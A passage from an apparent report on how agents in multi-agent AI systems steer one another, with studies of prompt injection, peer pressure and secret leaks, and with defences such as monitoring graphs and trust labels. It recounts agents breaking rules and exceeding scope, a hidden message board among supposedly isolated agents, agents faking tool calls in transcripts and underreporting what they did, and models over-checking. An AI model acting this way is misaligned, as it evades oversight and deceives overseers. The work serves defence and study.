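Five of the models in that study installed the malware for a user even though they had recognised it as malicious. A group of agents may carry on even when one of them recognises a danger and refuses. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three popular kits for building groups of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT.

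In the simplest attack, a user asks the system to show a file's contents. The contents imitate an error message, according to which the system must run the file to read it. The file-reading agent reports this to the orchestrator as a problem with the task, and the orchestrator tries to solve it by having another agent run the file. The orchestrator does this without being ordered to, because the message looks like a routine status report from one of its own agents and its job is to react to such reports.

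A version of this attack that started from a web page made the systems run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the kit and its settings. Three prompt injection templates from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems. Systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o never carried out the harmful action when a user asked for it outright, and usually refused, but they ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials when the attack came through the web page.

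In some runs, an agent spotted the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. Triedman and colleagues present these as striking examples and don't report how often they occurred. The models they used, including GPT-4o, are now old.

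These failures involve communication as much as judgement. The coding agent's warning appeared only in the code, while the orchestrator acted on the status report. A refusal protects the group only if it reaches the agent that decides what happens next and that agent treats it as a reason to stop. An orchestrator whose job is to get around obstacles may try to get around the refusal too.

### Watching teammates change their minds

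In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later published some of the messages the agents had left for one another. One agent acknowledged that the break-in was outside its scope, but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa of the security company Check Point describes a test of how much other agents' behaviour affects whether a model breaks a rule. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates. The experimenters had written all the updates in advance, so they could run each version hundreds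 of times and change one thing at a time.

| What the teammates did | Runs that broke the rule without it | Runs that broke the rule with it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that opening the folder would cost less than obeying | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 33% | 48% |
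| Four teammates did the same | 44% | 74% |
| Eight teammates did the same | 44% | 98% |

Direct pressure made the agent more likely to follow the rule. In one run it answered that the rule was "categorical". The teammates who changed their positions made no requests and gave no reasons, but eight of them were enough to make the agent break the rule almost every time. A monitor that looks for suspicious requests would have found none in their messages.

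The agent's own account would not have helped an investigator either. In more than 400 violations that followed a change of mind, it never named a teammate as a reason. About nine times in ten it gave no explanation, and the rest of the time it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted.

Laurmaa compares the result to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. He also suggests that the agent may instead take a change of mind as a sign of new information, which seems at least as likely. If eight colleagues first agree that a folder is off limits and then all open it, a reasonable observer might suspect that someone has changed the rule. The agent sometimes referred to the restriction as lifted, which fits this explanation. A useful follow-up would have whoever set the rule confirm, after the teammates changed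 their minds, that it still applied. If the agent still opened the folder, conformity would be the better explanation.

The experiment used one model, which Laurmaa does not name. Check Point also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which makes an effect easier to detect. An agent that almost never breaks a rule might be much harder to sway.

### Asking for a secret in exchange for help

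In tests at a hackathon sponsored by the AI Alignment Foundation, AE Studio found that direct requests from other agents could work. According to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the testers had coding agents fix a fault in a pricing service. Each agent held a private access token and was explicitly told to keep it secret. It could ask for help on a forum, but the 24 other AI agents there would assist only if it posted the token and ran an installation script.

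Across 181 trials with nine models, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. Head Topics doesn't report whether anyone on the ordinary forum asked for the token. If nobody did, the comparison shows the effect of being asked but doesn't isolate the extra effect of being asked by a crowd.

Results also varied widely between models, so the 15% average depends on which ones were tested and is a poor estimate for any particular system. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, said that most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, whose developers publish them for anyone to run. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials in a row. The Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused to take part, and its provider's content filters cut its trials short. Google's filters did the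 same for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Agents were more likely to run the script under pressure to succeed. When the testers told them that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran it, compared with 19% without the threat. In 49 runs where the instructions didn't mention the forum, 80% of the agents still opened it to look for help and 59% signed up, though only three posted the token and five ran the script.

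The agents rarely volunteered what they had done, but usually admitted it when asked. Of 43 that had shared the token, eight mentioned it unprompted and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of 117 that had run the script, 15 mentioned it unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. These counts are too high for the 181 main trials and must include other runs. The results are more encouraging than Check Point's, but the questions were different, and an agent can know that it posted a token without knowing which message led it to do so.

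Direct requests backfired at Check Point but sometimes worked at AE Studio. The choice of models may explain the difference, since Check Point used only one and some of AE Studio's models refused every time. The offers also differed. Check Point's teammates asked for a favour in return for past help, while AE Studio's forum withheld help the agent still needed.

### Would a lower rank have made a difference?

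Steering, as defined here, involves a low-trust agent and a more privileged one. Check Point's agent read messages from teammates of equal standing. AE Studio's forum fits this definition better, because the swarm consisted of strangers and the coding agent held a secret they lacked. But neither team varied how much reason the receiver had to trust the sender.

It is therefore unclear how the results would change if the agent knew the messages came from a lower-ranked agent. A payments agent might discount a report if it were told in its instructions that the sender reads email from strangers. Or it might note the warning but still pay the new account, because the report looks normal and paying invoices is its job. Lupinacci and colleagues' results make the second outcome plausible, but they did not vary the sender's rank either.

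The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would keep the receiver, its task and the message the same, and describe the sender in turn as the user, the orchestrator, a peer agent, and a sub-agent that reads outside material. If obedience fell at each step, telling agents about one another's trust levels would be a worthwhile defence. If it hardly changed, developers would have to enforce those levels outside the model.

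### Judging agents by their record

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether models can decide whom to believe by who has been right before, as people often do. They gave small models, with about three billion parameters each, maths and coding questions along with answers from two other agents. The models could also see five earlier rounds, in which one agent had always been right and the other always wrong.

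After training that rewarded only correct final answers, the models used the other agents' answers but learned little from their track records. Zhou and colleagues showed this by swapping the two agents' roles in the final round, so that the previously reliable agent was wrong and the unreliable one was right. A model that relied on past performance should have done much worse, but in most cases accuracy changed only modestly.

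The models did much worse when both of the other agents were wrong. Qwen 2.5-3B, for example, got 64.9% of the maths questions right after training to work alone. After training to use the other agents' answers, it got 73.0% right when one of those agents was reliable, but only 5.4% when both were wrong. Seeing the agents' reasoning as well as their answers helped, though accuracy still fell from 86.5% with one reliable agent to 48.7% with both wrong.

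The team's remedy splits the work into two steps. The model first sees only the past rounds and writes an assessment of each agent. It then receives that assessment with the new question and answers, but not the past rounds, so it can't skip the record and choose whichever answer looks most convincing. Even without further training, the split raised Qwen's accuracy on the coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7% when the model saw only the agents' answers. The team then added a reward for naming the more reliable agent. With the full method, a four-billion-parameter model outperformed one about eight times its size that ignored the record, and Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect results for frontier models.

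So models can learn from agents' histories which ones are reliable, at least when one is consistently right and the answers can be checked. This helps against an agent that is bad at its job, but much less against prompt injection, because the agent that delivers the harmful message may have an excellent record. The invoice reader could report hundreds of invoices correctly before the bogus email arrives. The swap test is similar, in that a previously reliable agent suddenly gives a wrong answer. The small models did fairly well on that test only because they had ignored the record, and a model that had learned to rely on it would be easier to fool.

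### Checking too much

Models don't always trust too readily. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios with partners who sometimes made mistakes. In each scenario, the model made three decisions, such as whether to delegate a task, check the result, help the partner, or take over. The instructions stated the costs and how each partner's performance could change, so the researchers could calculate the best choice for each decision.

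The score for an action *a*, taken after a history *h* of earlier actions and feedback, is its regret, *Q\*(h, a) − V\*(h)*. *Q\*(h, a)* is the expected total cost from that point on if the model takes *a* and then makes the best choices available. *V\*(h)* is the lowest expected total cost that any action could achieve. A check is worthwhile only if it is likely to reduce the cost of later decisions by more than the check itself adds.

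GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%. Many mistakes came from excessive caution. In 32 scenarios where checking was a waste of money, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Of the models' 108 unnecessary checks, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

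Chu and Huang also gave the models pairs of histories that differed in how the partner performed. Gemini and Claude Sonnet changed their behaviour whenever they should have, but sometimes chose more protection than they needed. In one case, they bought extra protection after a partner succeeded, and even more after it failed.

The partners in this test were imperfect but not hostile, and the models knew the relevant odds, which no attacker would supply. Still, the results make it hard to say that models in general are too trusting. The same kind of system may check too much when the task asks it to weigh reliability against cost, and not at all when its task is to carry out whatever another agent sends. For the payments agent, phoning a supplier takes a few minutes and a wrong payment costs 8,400 euros, so it should clearly phone. It is harder to get the agent to recognize that an ordinary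 report from a colleague requires a decision about whether to check.

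## Recording message flows and blocking risky paths

Software outside the payments agent can determine when to check a report, as long as it has a record of where the report came from. The software that delivers messages and runs tools has to create that record, because agents may leave out what influenced them, as Check Point's agent did, or report success despite noticing a danger, as in the Crew AI runs.

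### What to record

A useful record of a group of agents contains the following:

- **Sender and receiver.** The delivery software should fill these in, because an agent can claim any name in the text of a message.
- **Content.** The fact that the invoice reader wrote to the coordinator says nothing about whether it passed on an amount or an account number.
- **Time.** A message can only affect what happens after it arrives.
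- **Acting identity.** This is the account an agent uses for an action. Google's triage agent posted from a collaborator's account, and the gate saw only the collaborator.
- **Original requester.** This is the person whose request started the work, such as the administrator in the ServiceNow case.
- **Reads and writes of shared memory.** Shared memory is any place where one agent can leave text and another can find it.
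- **Tool calls with their arguments.** A log that says only "payment sent" looks the same whether the money went to the supplier or to a thief.

Here is how the invoice fraud would look in such a log if the invoice reader also saved the new account number in notes that all three agents share.

| Time | From | To | What passed | Acting identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Clerk | Coordinator | Request to pay the morning's invoices | Clerk |
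| 09:01 | Coordinator | Invoice reader | Task: extract the invoice details | Coordinator |
| 09:02 | Invoice reader | Mailbox | Tool call: open the newest message | Invoice reader |
| 09:02 | Mailbox | Invoice reader | Email from an outside address, with an invoice for 8,400 euros and a new account number | Mail server |
| 09:03 | Invoice reader | Shared notes | Write: the supplier's new account number | Invoice reader |
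| 09:03 | Invoice reader | Coordinator | 8,400 euros, new account number | Invoice reader |
| 09:04 | Coordinator | Payments agent | Task: pay 8,400 euros to the new account | Coordinator |
| 09:05 | Payments agent | Bank transfer tool | Tool call: 8,400 euros, new account number | The company's bank login |

The table has no column for the original requester because that was the clerk in every row. A check on the requester alone would therefore approve the payment. The outsider appears only once, as the source of the email at 09:02.

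### From log to graph

Eight rows are easy to read, but a busy system produces thousands. A program can search them more easily as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Every person, agent, tool and store of shared memory becomes a node, and every row becomes an arrow from sender to receiver. The invoice log gives seven nodes and eight arrows. The dangerous route is then a chain of four arrows:

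mailbox → invoice reader → coordinator → payments agent → bank transfer tool

Each arrow also needs a timestamp. An arrow (*u*, *v*, *t*) records that something passed from *u* to *v* at time *t*. Information can have travelled along a chain of arrows only if *t*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ *t<sub>k</sub>*. If the coordinator had sent the payments agent its task at 09:00, before anyone opened the email, the arrows would still lead from the mailbox to the bank, but the email could not have affected the payment.

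A chain with its times in order shows only that a path existed, which is the first condition for steering. The amount and the account number travelled along the same four arrows, so the shape of the graph can't show which of the two the reader is allowed to decide.

### Having a language model judge the graph

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that builds such a graph while the agents work and uses language models to judge it. The monitor first uses the system's configuration to draw a static graph of which agents may contact one another and which tools they can use. It then draws a second graph of what the agents actually do, where each arrow records the time, the message, the tool's arguments and response, and any reasoning the agent wrote down.

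SentinelAgent uses one model to check each agent for signs that someone has persuaded it to break its rules or that it has invented a tool call, and another tool to check the messages between nodes for injected instructions. It then compares the paths in the graph with a library of known attack paths. When it finds a match, it repeats the earlier checks along that path with a stricter threshold. If these find nothing wrong, a person judges the path.

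A language model drafts the library from the agents' roles and permissions, and security staff correct it. He et al. considered treating every path the model had not predicted as an attack, but expected this would cause too many false alarms.

Their first case study shows why the path alone isn't enough to detect an attack. An email assistant has one agent that sorts incoming mail, one that summarises important messages and one that answers routine ones. A stranger's email asked the assistant to forward it to a third person, and the answering agent did so, passing on a link to a malicious website. The email took the same path as any routine message that gets a reply, but the attack could be detected from the content and the recipient's address. The team also lists the step from the sorting agent to the answering agent as a warning sign, which is odd because routine replies require that step.

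The answering agent had instructions to forward emails "if necessary", but they didn't specify who decides what is necessary. A judge can flag the address as unusual, but it can't check whether the sender had the authority to choose that address, because nobody had written that down.

In a variation, a stranger asked what the user was doing at that moment. The assistant checked the calendar, which it was allowed to do for scheduling, and replied that the user was at dinner with his wife. Again, the right agents and tools were involved, but the reply revealed too much.

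The other case study used Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that handle files, browse the web and run code. A file contained an instruction to run a script, much as in Triedman and colleagues' attacks, and the script sent private data to an outside server. In the published trace, the agent that runs code first warned about the remote connection, then ran the script after a one-word approval appeared under the user's name. The case is a less clear example of steering because a user can authorise a script.

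He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, so the case studies show that the design can work but not how often it does. They also acknowledge that SentinelAgent depends on a language model, which can produce false output or be manipulated by hostile text. The paper lists permissions, memory contents and past violations among the things SentinelAgent records, but not the original requester or the acting identity.

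### Judging by fixed rules

Ji and colleagues argue against defences that rely on models, because an attacker's text can fool the model that judges it as well as the model that acts on it. Their SEAgent, introduced earlier as a defence against privilege escalation, decides by fixed rules instead. The rules refer to labels instead of naming every agent and tool, and they are mandatory, meaning agents can't waive them.

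SEAgent builds its graph as the agents work. It starts with two nodes, the user and the first agent, and an arrow between them. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds a new node for that call, stores the arguments there, and draws an arrow from the agent to the node. If the tool returns a result, SEAgent draws an arrow back to the agent. When an agent retrieves text from a database, SEAgent adds an arrow from the database to the agent, and when one agent messages another, it adds an arrow from sender to receiver.

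The labels come from whoever sets up the system:

| What carries the label | Property | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external or physical |
| Tool | Kind of action | Read, write or execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high |
| Tool or database | Integrity of what it returns | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Tool or database | Privacy of what it returns | General or personal |
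| Agent | Integrity | Trusted (from a verified source) or unfiltered |

A policy has three lines. The first gives the decision, which can be to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. The next describes a path in the graph, where an asterisk can stand for any nodes in between. The last states which labels or arguments the nodes on the path must have. The invoice company could, for example, write a policy that asks the clerk before any email leads to a highly sensitive action:

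```
Goal ask
Path tool:read_email -> * -> tool:$B
Rule B.sensitivity=="HIGH"
```

Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for their tests, all of which deny the action:

| Where the path starts | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| An external tool that returns unfiltered content | A tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes |
| A highly sensitive tool that returns personal data | The tool that sends email |
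| An unfiltered database | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unfiltered agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

Before a tool runs, SEAgent sorts the policies from most to least specific, ranking those that name more node types and use fewer asterisks higher. It then applies only the first policy whose path appears in the graph and whose conditions hold. If no policy matches, the tool runs.

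This default keeps agents useful when nobody has thought of a rule for what they are doing, but it makes security depend heavily on the labels. In the ServiceNow case, a customer would probably have labelled both agents as trusted because they came from ServiceNow. The customer might also reasonably have labelled the tool that reads tickets as local because the tickets were in the company's own system, even though people with few privileges can write them. None of the four policies would then have matched the path from the planted ticket to the record manager, and SEAgent would have allowed it.

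In the invoice example, by contrast, the first policy would block the theft, because a mailbox is clearly an external source of unfiltered content and a bank transfer is highly sensitive. But it would also block every other payment based on an emailed invoice, which is the same problem Biba's rule had.

The company could have SEAgent ask the clerk instead. The clerk would see the path and a short description of the risk, and could refuse the payment, allow it once or always allow the pattern. Always allowing it creates a new policy for that exact flow, which SEAgent then prioritizes. If the clerk chose this option after 50 genuine invoices, the bogus invoice could get through because it takes the same path. Limiting the saved policy to one account number would help, but Ji and colleagues describe the policy only as a concrete path.

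Policies can also test a tool's arguments against a text pattern, for example to check that a web address belongs to a certain site. A company could use this to deny any transfer to an account that isn't on a list. That would separate the account from the amount, as the definition of steering requires. But the pattern is fixed text inside a policy, so someone would have to update it whenever the supplier register changed. None of the four policies tests arguments. Ji and colleagues designed the labels around what a tool does and returns because an attacker may control its arguments.

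### Starting afresh after each request

A round in SEAgent starts with a user's request and ends when no agent has anything left to do. SEAgent then deletes both the graph and the text the agents were working from. Ji and colleagues justify the deletion by showing what would go wrong without it.

If SEAgent kept everything between rounds, a web search in one round would still be in the graph when the user asked for a photo in the next. SEAgent would find a path from untrusted content to a sensitive tool and raise a false alarm, even though the two requests are unrelated. If it deleted only the graph, it could miss an attack. For example, a search result might contain an instruction to grant access to the user's location at the next request. The instruction would stay in the agent's memory, but the new graph would not show where it came from.

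Users sometimes refer back to earlier requests, so SEAgent keeps a separate memory of every past request and tool response, each marked with its origin. A language model selects the entries that matter for the new request, and SEAgent adds them and their old connections to the new round. The model can't rewrite the entries, so an instruction from an old search result is still marked with its origin when it is reused.

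Each agent has its own memory of this kind, but notes that several agents share through an ordinary tool are harder to handle. Suppose the payments agent opens the shared notes the following Monday and finds the supplier's new account number. In the new graph, the number comes from the notes tool, which has one fixed label for everything it returns. If that label is "trusted", the graph no longer shows that the number came from an outside email. To prevent this, the number itself would need a label that stays with it when an agent saves and reads it. Ji and colleagues list fixed labels as a limitation, but also point out that such labels make decisions predictable and easy to audit.

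### Stopping the smart lock

The attack in which a search agent gets a smart lock agent to open the front door illustrates the rules. Before anything runs, the search agent is labeled "unfiltered" because it came from a third party and nobody has verified it. The tool that unlocks the door has high sensitivity.

The user asks the search agent to look something up, and SEAgent draws an arrow from the user to the agent. The search agent broadcasts its request to unlock the door, which adds an arrow to the smart lock agent. The smart lock agent complies and calls the unlocking tool. SEAgent adds a node for the call and finds this path:

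search agent → smart lock agent → unlocking tool

SEAgent's policy matches any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool above low sensitivity. When it finds a match, SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

The smart lock agent was just as easy to persuade as before, but its decision was no longer final. The asterisk in the policy also prevents the search agent from getting around it by sending its request through two or three other agents. Ji and colleagues found that text planted in a web page could make an honest search agent send the same request. If that agent were labeled "trusted", the policy on unfiltered agents would not apply, but the policy on external content should still stop the attack, provided the search tool is labeled correctly.

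The rule could be too strict in a system where agents broadcast. The search agent's message goes to every agent in the household, so if SEAgent draws an arrow to each of them, they are all downstream of an unfiltered agent. None of them could then use a tool above low sensitivity for the rest of the round, even to do something the user had asked for.

SEAgent's arrows, as Ji and colleagues define them, also have no timestamps. SEAgent adds each tool call only when it happens, which puts most events in the right order. But suppose a coordinator gives the payments agent a task, the coordinator then reads some outside text, and the payments agent then calls a tool. The arrows would form a path from the outside text to the tool, even though the coordinator read the text too late for it to affect the task. SEAgent would block the call unless it tracks times in some other way. Measuring how often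 such false alarms occur would require a test with many agents doing ordinary work.

### What the tests showed

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against prompt injection with AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a single agent uses 74 tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. With no defence, 39.14% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 10.42% in the travel tasks to 84.13% in the Slack tasks. None succeeded with SEAgent, and 0.82% succeeded with IsolateGPT, a defence that uses a language model to plan the work and isolates the tools from one another.

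They also tested SEAgent on a second set of attacks, InjecAgent, which they extended so that some of the harmful text came from a database. SEAgent again stopped every attack. With IsolateGPT, up to 54.55% of attacks succeeded when the planted text reached its planner. SEAgent's policies blocked actions about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. For example, database attacks intended to cause physical harm succeeded 80.00% of the time without a defence, and SEAgent blocked actions 78.82% of the time. In the remaining cases, the agent presumably ignored the planted text, so SEAgent had nothing to block.

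A rate of 0% is less surprising for fixed rules than for a trained detector, because once the labels are right, the rules block every attack that follows a forbidden path. The result therefore shows that the labels and four policies covered the attacks in these collections. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this by asking how SEAgent performs "given proper labels". A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The AgentDojo results also don't include how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with SEAgent running, which matters because a system that blocked every tool would also score 0%.

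The team tested SEAgent for false alarms on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks for a single agent. In one version, they rewrote each conversation as a single request and left SEAgent's memory off. SEAgent raised only two false alarms in this version, both in tasks with three or more tools. In each, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these alarms, as Ji and colleagues suggest, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let an attacker's edit lead to a sensitive action.

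The other version kept the original conversations and stored the earlier turns in SEAgent's memory. Correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on two-tool tasks, but rose on tasks with one tool and on those with three or more. Overall, it fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference. They don't explain the drop on two-tool tasks or report false alarms for this version. The memory model may have left out something the agent needed, or the policies may have blocked useful calls, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

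| Test | Measure | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, one agent | Attacks that succeeded | 39.14% | 0% |
| API-Bank, single requests | Correctness, two tools | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| API-Bank, conversations with memory | Correctness, two tools | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Travel tasks, nine agents, no policies enforced | Goals reached | 71.97% | 74.24% |
| Mortgage tasks, five agents, no policies enforced | Goals reached | 52.46% | 63.11% |

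The evidence is thinnest for groups of agents. Ji and colleagues present the smart lock attack as a case study because they found no large collection of attacks in which one agent manipulates another. The travel and mortgage tasks did involve groups, but a language model simulated the tools, so the team gave the tools no labels and enforced no policies. Blocking therefore can't explain the better results in those tests, and the tests don't measure false alarms. They mainly show that SEAgent's memory didn't interfere with the tasks and reduced the amount of text the models had to process.

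The checks add little delay. In the same tests, each took about 6 milliseconds on average for the travel tasks and 3 milliseconds for the mortgage tasks, while whole tasks took around half a minute or more. A company that is unsure about the policies could therefore run the checks for a few weeks without blocking anything and count how many legitimate actions they would have stopped.

### Flows that never reach the log

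SentinelAgent and SEAgent can only follow messages that pass through software they monitor. The two Google agents communicated through a public comment, so to link them, a monitor would have to treat the web page as shared memory and match the comment written in one workflow with the one read in the other.

Messages to and from other organisations are harder to follow because each side has only its own part of the log. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could see the whole path until they compared records. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved in an account with an outside company. Hugging Face had already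 replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and an OpenAI server name.

### The Hugging Face message board

The agents in that incident also used a channel that nobody had designed for messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

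Each agent was working in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, but all of them could install software packages from a storage service called Artifactory. One agent found that it could create folders there and that other agents could see their names. It put a request for help in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way.

A complete log of tool calls would have contained these messages, but only as folder names in calls to Artifactory, with nothing recorded as a message from one agent to another. SEAgent's graph would also have missed the connection, because it makes a new node for every tool call and would have drawn no arrow between one agent's write and another agent's read. Each run would also have had its own graph. The storage service needs a single node that lasts across runs, like the one SentinelAgent's design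 gives to the shared ledger in Magentic-One.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the board. According to OpenAI, agents in an earlier training run had left notes for one another in Artifactory files as early as 12 May. They needed no security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all a login for installing packages. An internal team observed an agent using the board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

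In early July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new work, but the leaders handling incidents were unaware of the board or its importance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came on 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Unusual calls involving accounts and permissions triggered the alert, not any of the messages.

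So inadequate recording was only part of the failure. Some people at OpenAI had seen the board and described it correctly weeks earlier, but they had no rule that communication between supposedly isolated agents is serious whatever the agents say. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

### Reading the messages afterwards

Even with OpenAI's help, METR found it difficult to reconstruct the conversations. The part of Artifactory that served as the main board held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark messages, and most of these were fragments of files the agents had split up. METR reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

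METR then had to work out which agent had written each message. It drew a random sample of 100 messages and searched about 1,300 agents' transcripts for the action that had created each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because sandboxes had reset and erased recent events. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI could supply. The agents had also sent some messages outside the board, for example through other parts of Artifactory or files on outside services.

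Some agents had also found a way to make a transcript show one tool call while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, easily spotted tests, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that false outputs appeared in the transcripts it received from OpenAI, unless the logs and transcripts are different records. Either way, a machine that the agent can't change should log the tool calls.

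There was too much text for people to read, so METR used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse it. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted harmful code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR says it could not rule out that the model deliberately misled it. A monitor like SentinelAgent would face the same problem while the agents it was monitoring were still running, with less time to check the judge's work.

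METR found the messages and excerpts from the agents' written reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context. But when agents came across the board, they often wrote in their reasoning, with great excitement, that they had discovered others. A monitor that read this reasoning could have detected the channel even if nobody had thought to log folder names. OpenAI has since extended such monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

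That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But it is OpenAI's own assessment, made after it knew what to look for, and people who received the warning in June decided to let the evaluation continue.

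## Carrying trust labels along with the data

Information-flow control gives each value a trust label based on where the value came from. Software passes the label on whenever something uses the value, and checks the labels before an action. Information-flow control can therefore block the bogus account number without also blocking the amount, which a rule about paths can't do.

### Denning's lattice

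Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) sets out the rules such labels have to follow. Her examples are about secrecy. A report that draws on one secret file and one public file is secret, so a program may not copy it anywhere public. With trust, the lower label carries over instead of the higher one. If one of a report's two sources is unreliable, the report is unreliable too, and a program shouldn't use it to decide anything important.

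Let *I(x)* be the trust level of a value *x*. If a program computes *y* from several values, *y* gets the lowest trust level among them:

*I(y)* = min(*I(x*<sub>1</sub>*)*, …, *I(x<sub>n</sub>)*)

A tool *f* that requires trust level *R(f)* may run on those values only if

min(*I(x*<sub>1</sub>*)*, …, *I(x<sub>n</sub>)*) ≥ *R(f)*

One untrusted input is therefore enough to block the call.

Taking the minimum works when the levels form a single ranking, but some sets of labels don't. A company might have one label for text its accountants have checked and another for text its lawyers have checked, with neither above the other. Denning's condition is that the labels form a lattice, meaning any two labels have a single nearest label above both and a single nearest label below both. A value built from both texts gets the nearest label below their two labels, which replaces the minimum in the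 formula.

Denning also showed that if each step obeys the rule, any sequence of steps does too. So a system with labelled values only has to check the labels at the next action, however many agents the values have passed through, whereas SEAgent has to search its graph for forbidden paths.

Data can affect other data without being copied into it. Denning calls this an implicit flow and gives the example of a program that sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero, so whoever controls *a* controls whether *b* changes. An email marked as a final reminder could similarly make the payments agent pay today instead of next week, even if the amount and the account came from the company's own records.

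### One email stops every payment

Labels can also belong to the agents that read the data. Each time an agent *s* reads *o*, Biba's low-water mark updates the agent's level:

*I(s)* ← min(*I(s)*, *I(o)*)

In a variant described in lecture slides from Purdue University, anything the agent then modifies also drops to min(*I(s)*, *I(o)*). This suits agents that share notes, because an agent that has read a stranger's email may copy the stranger's text into the notes.

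Suppose the company has two levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and bank transfers require level 1. All three agents start at 1.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | The invoice reader opens an outside email, which has level 0 | The invoice reader drops to 0 |
| 09:03 | The coordinator reads the invoice reader's report | The coordinator drops to 0 |
| 09:04 | The payments agent reads the coordinator's task | The payments agent drops to 0 |
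| 09:05 | The payments agent tries to pay the invoice | The software refuses |
| 09:10 | The clerk asks for the office rent to be paid | The software refuses, because the payments agent is still at 0 |

The rent payment is blocked even though it has nothing to do with the email. Security researchers call this problem label creep. Labels can become less trusted but never more trusted, so eventually nearly everything is marked untrusted and the labels are no longer useful. Clearing the agents' memory after each request would let the company pay its rent, but not any invoice that arrived by email.

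Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how enforcing trust labels affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. They ran the AgentDojo tasks on GPT-4o with one label for the whole conversation, which changed to untrusted as soon as the model read anything untrusted. With no attacks under way, enforcing the label reduced completion from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks. Only the travel tasks were unaffected, because most of the tools they needed were allowed to run on untrusted text.

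### How FIDES hides untrusted text

The same team, from Microsoft, built FIDES to reduce this loss. Its main idea is to keep untrusted text away from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses what to do next. Here is how FIDES would handle an invoice:

1. FIDES labels the clerk's request as trusted, and the planner's conversation starts with that label.
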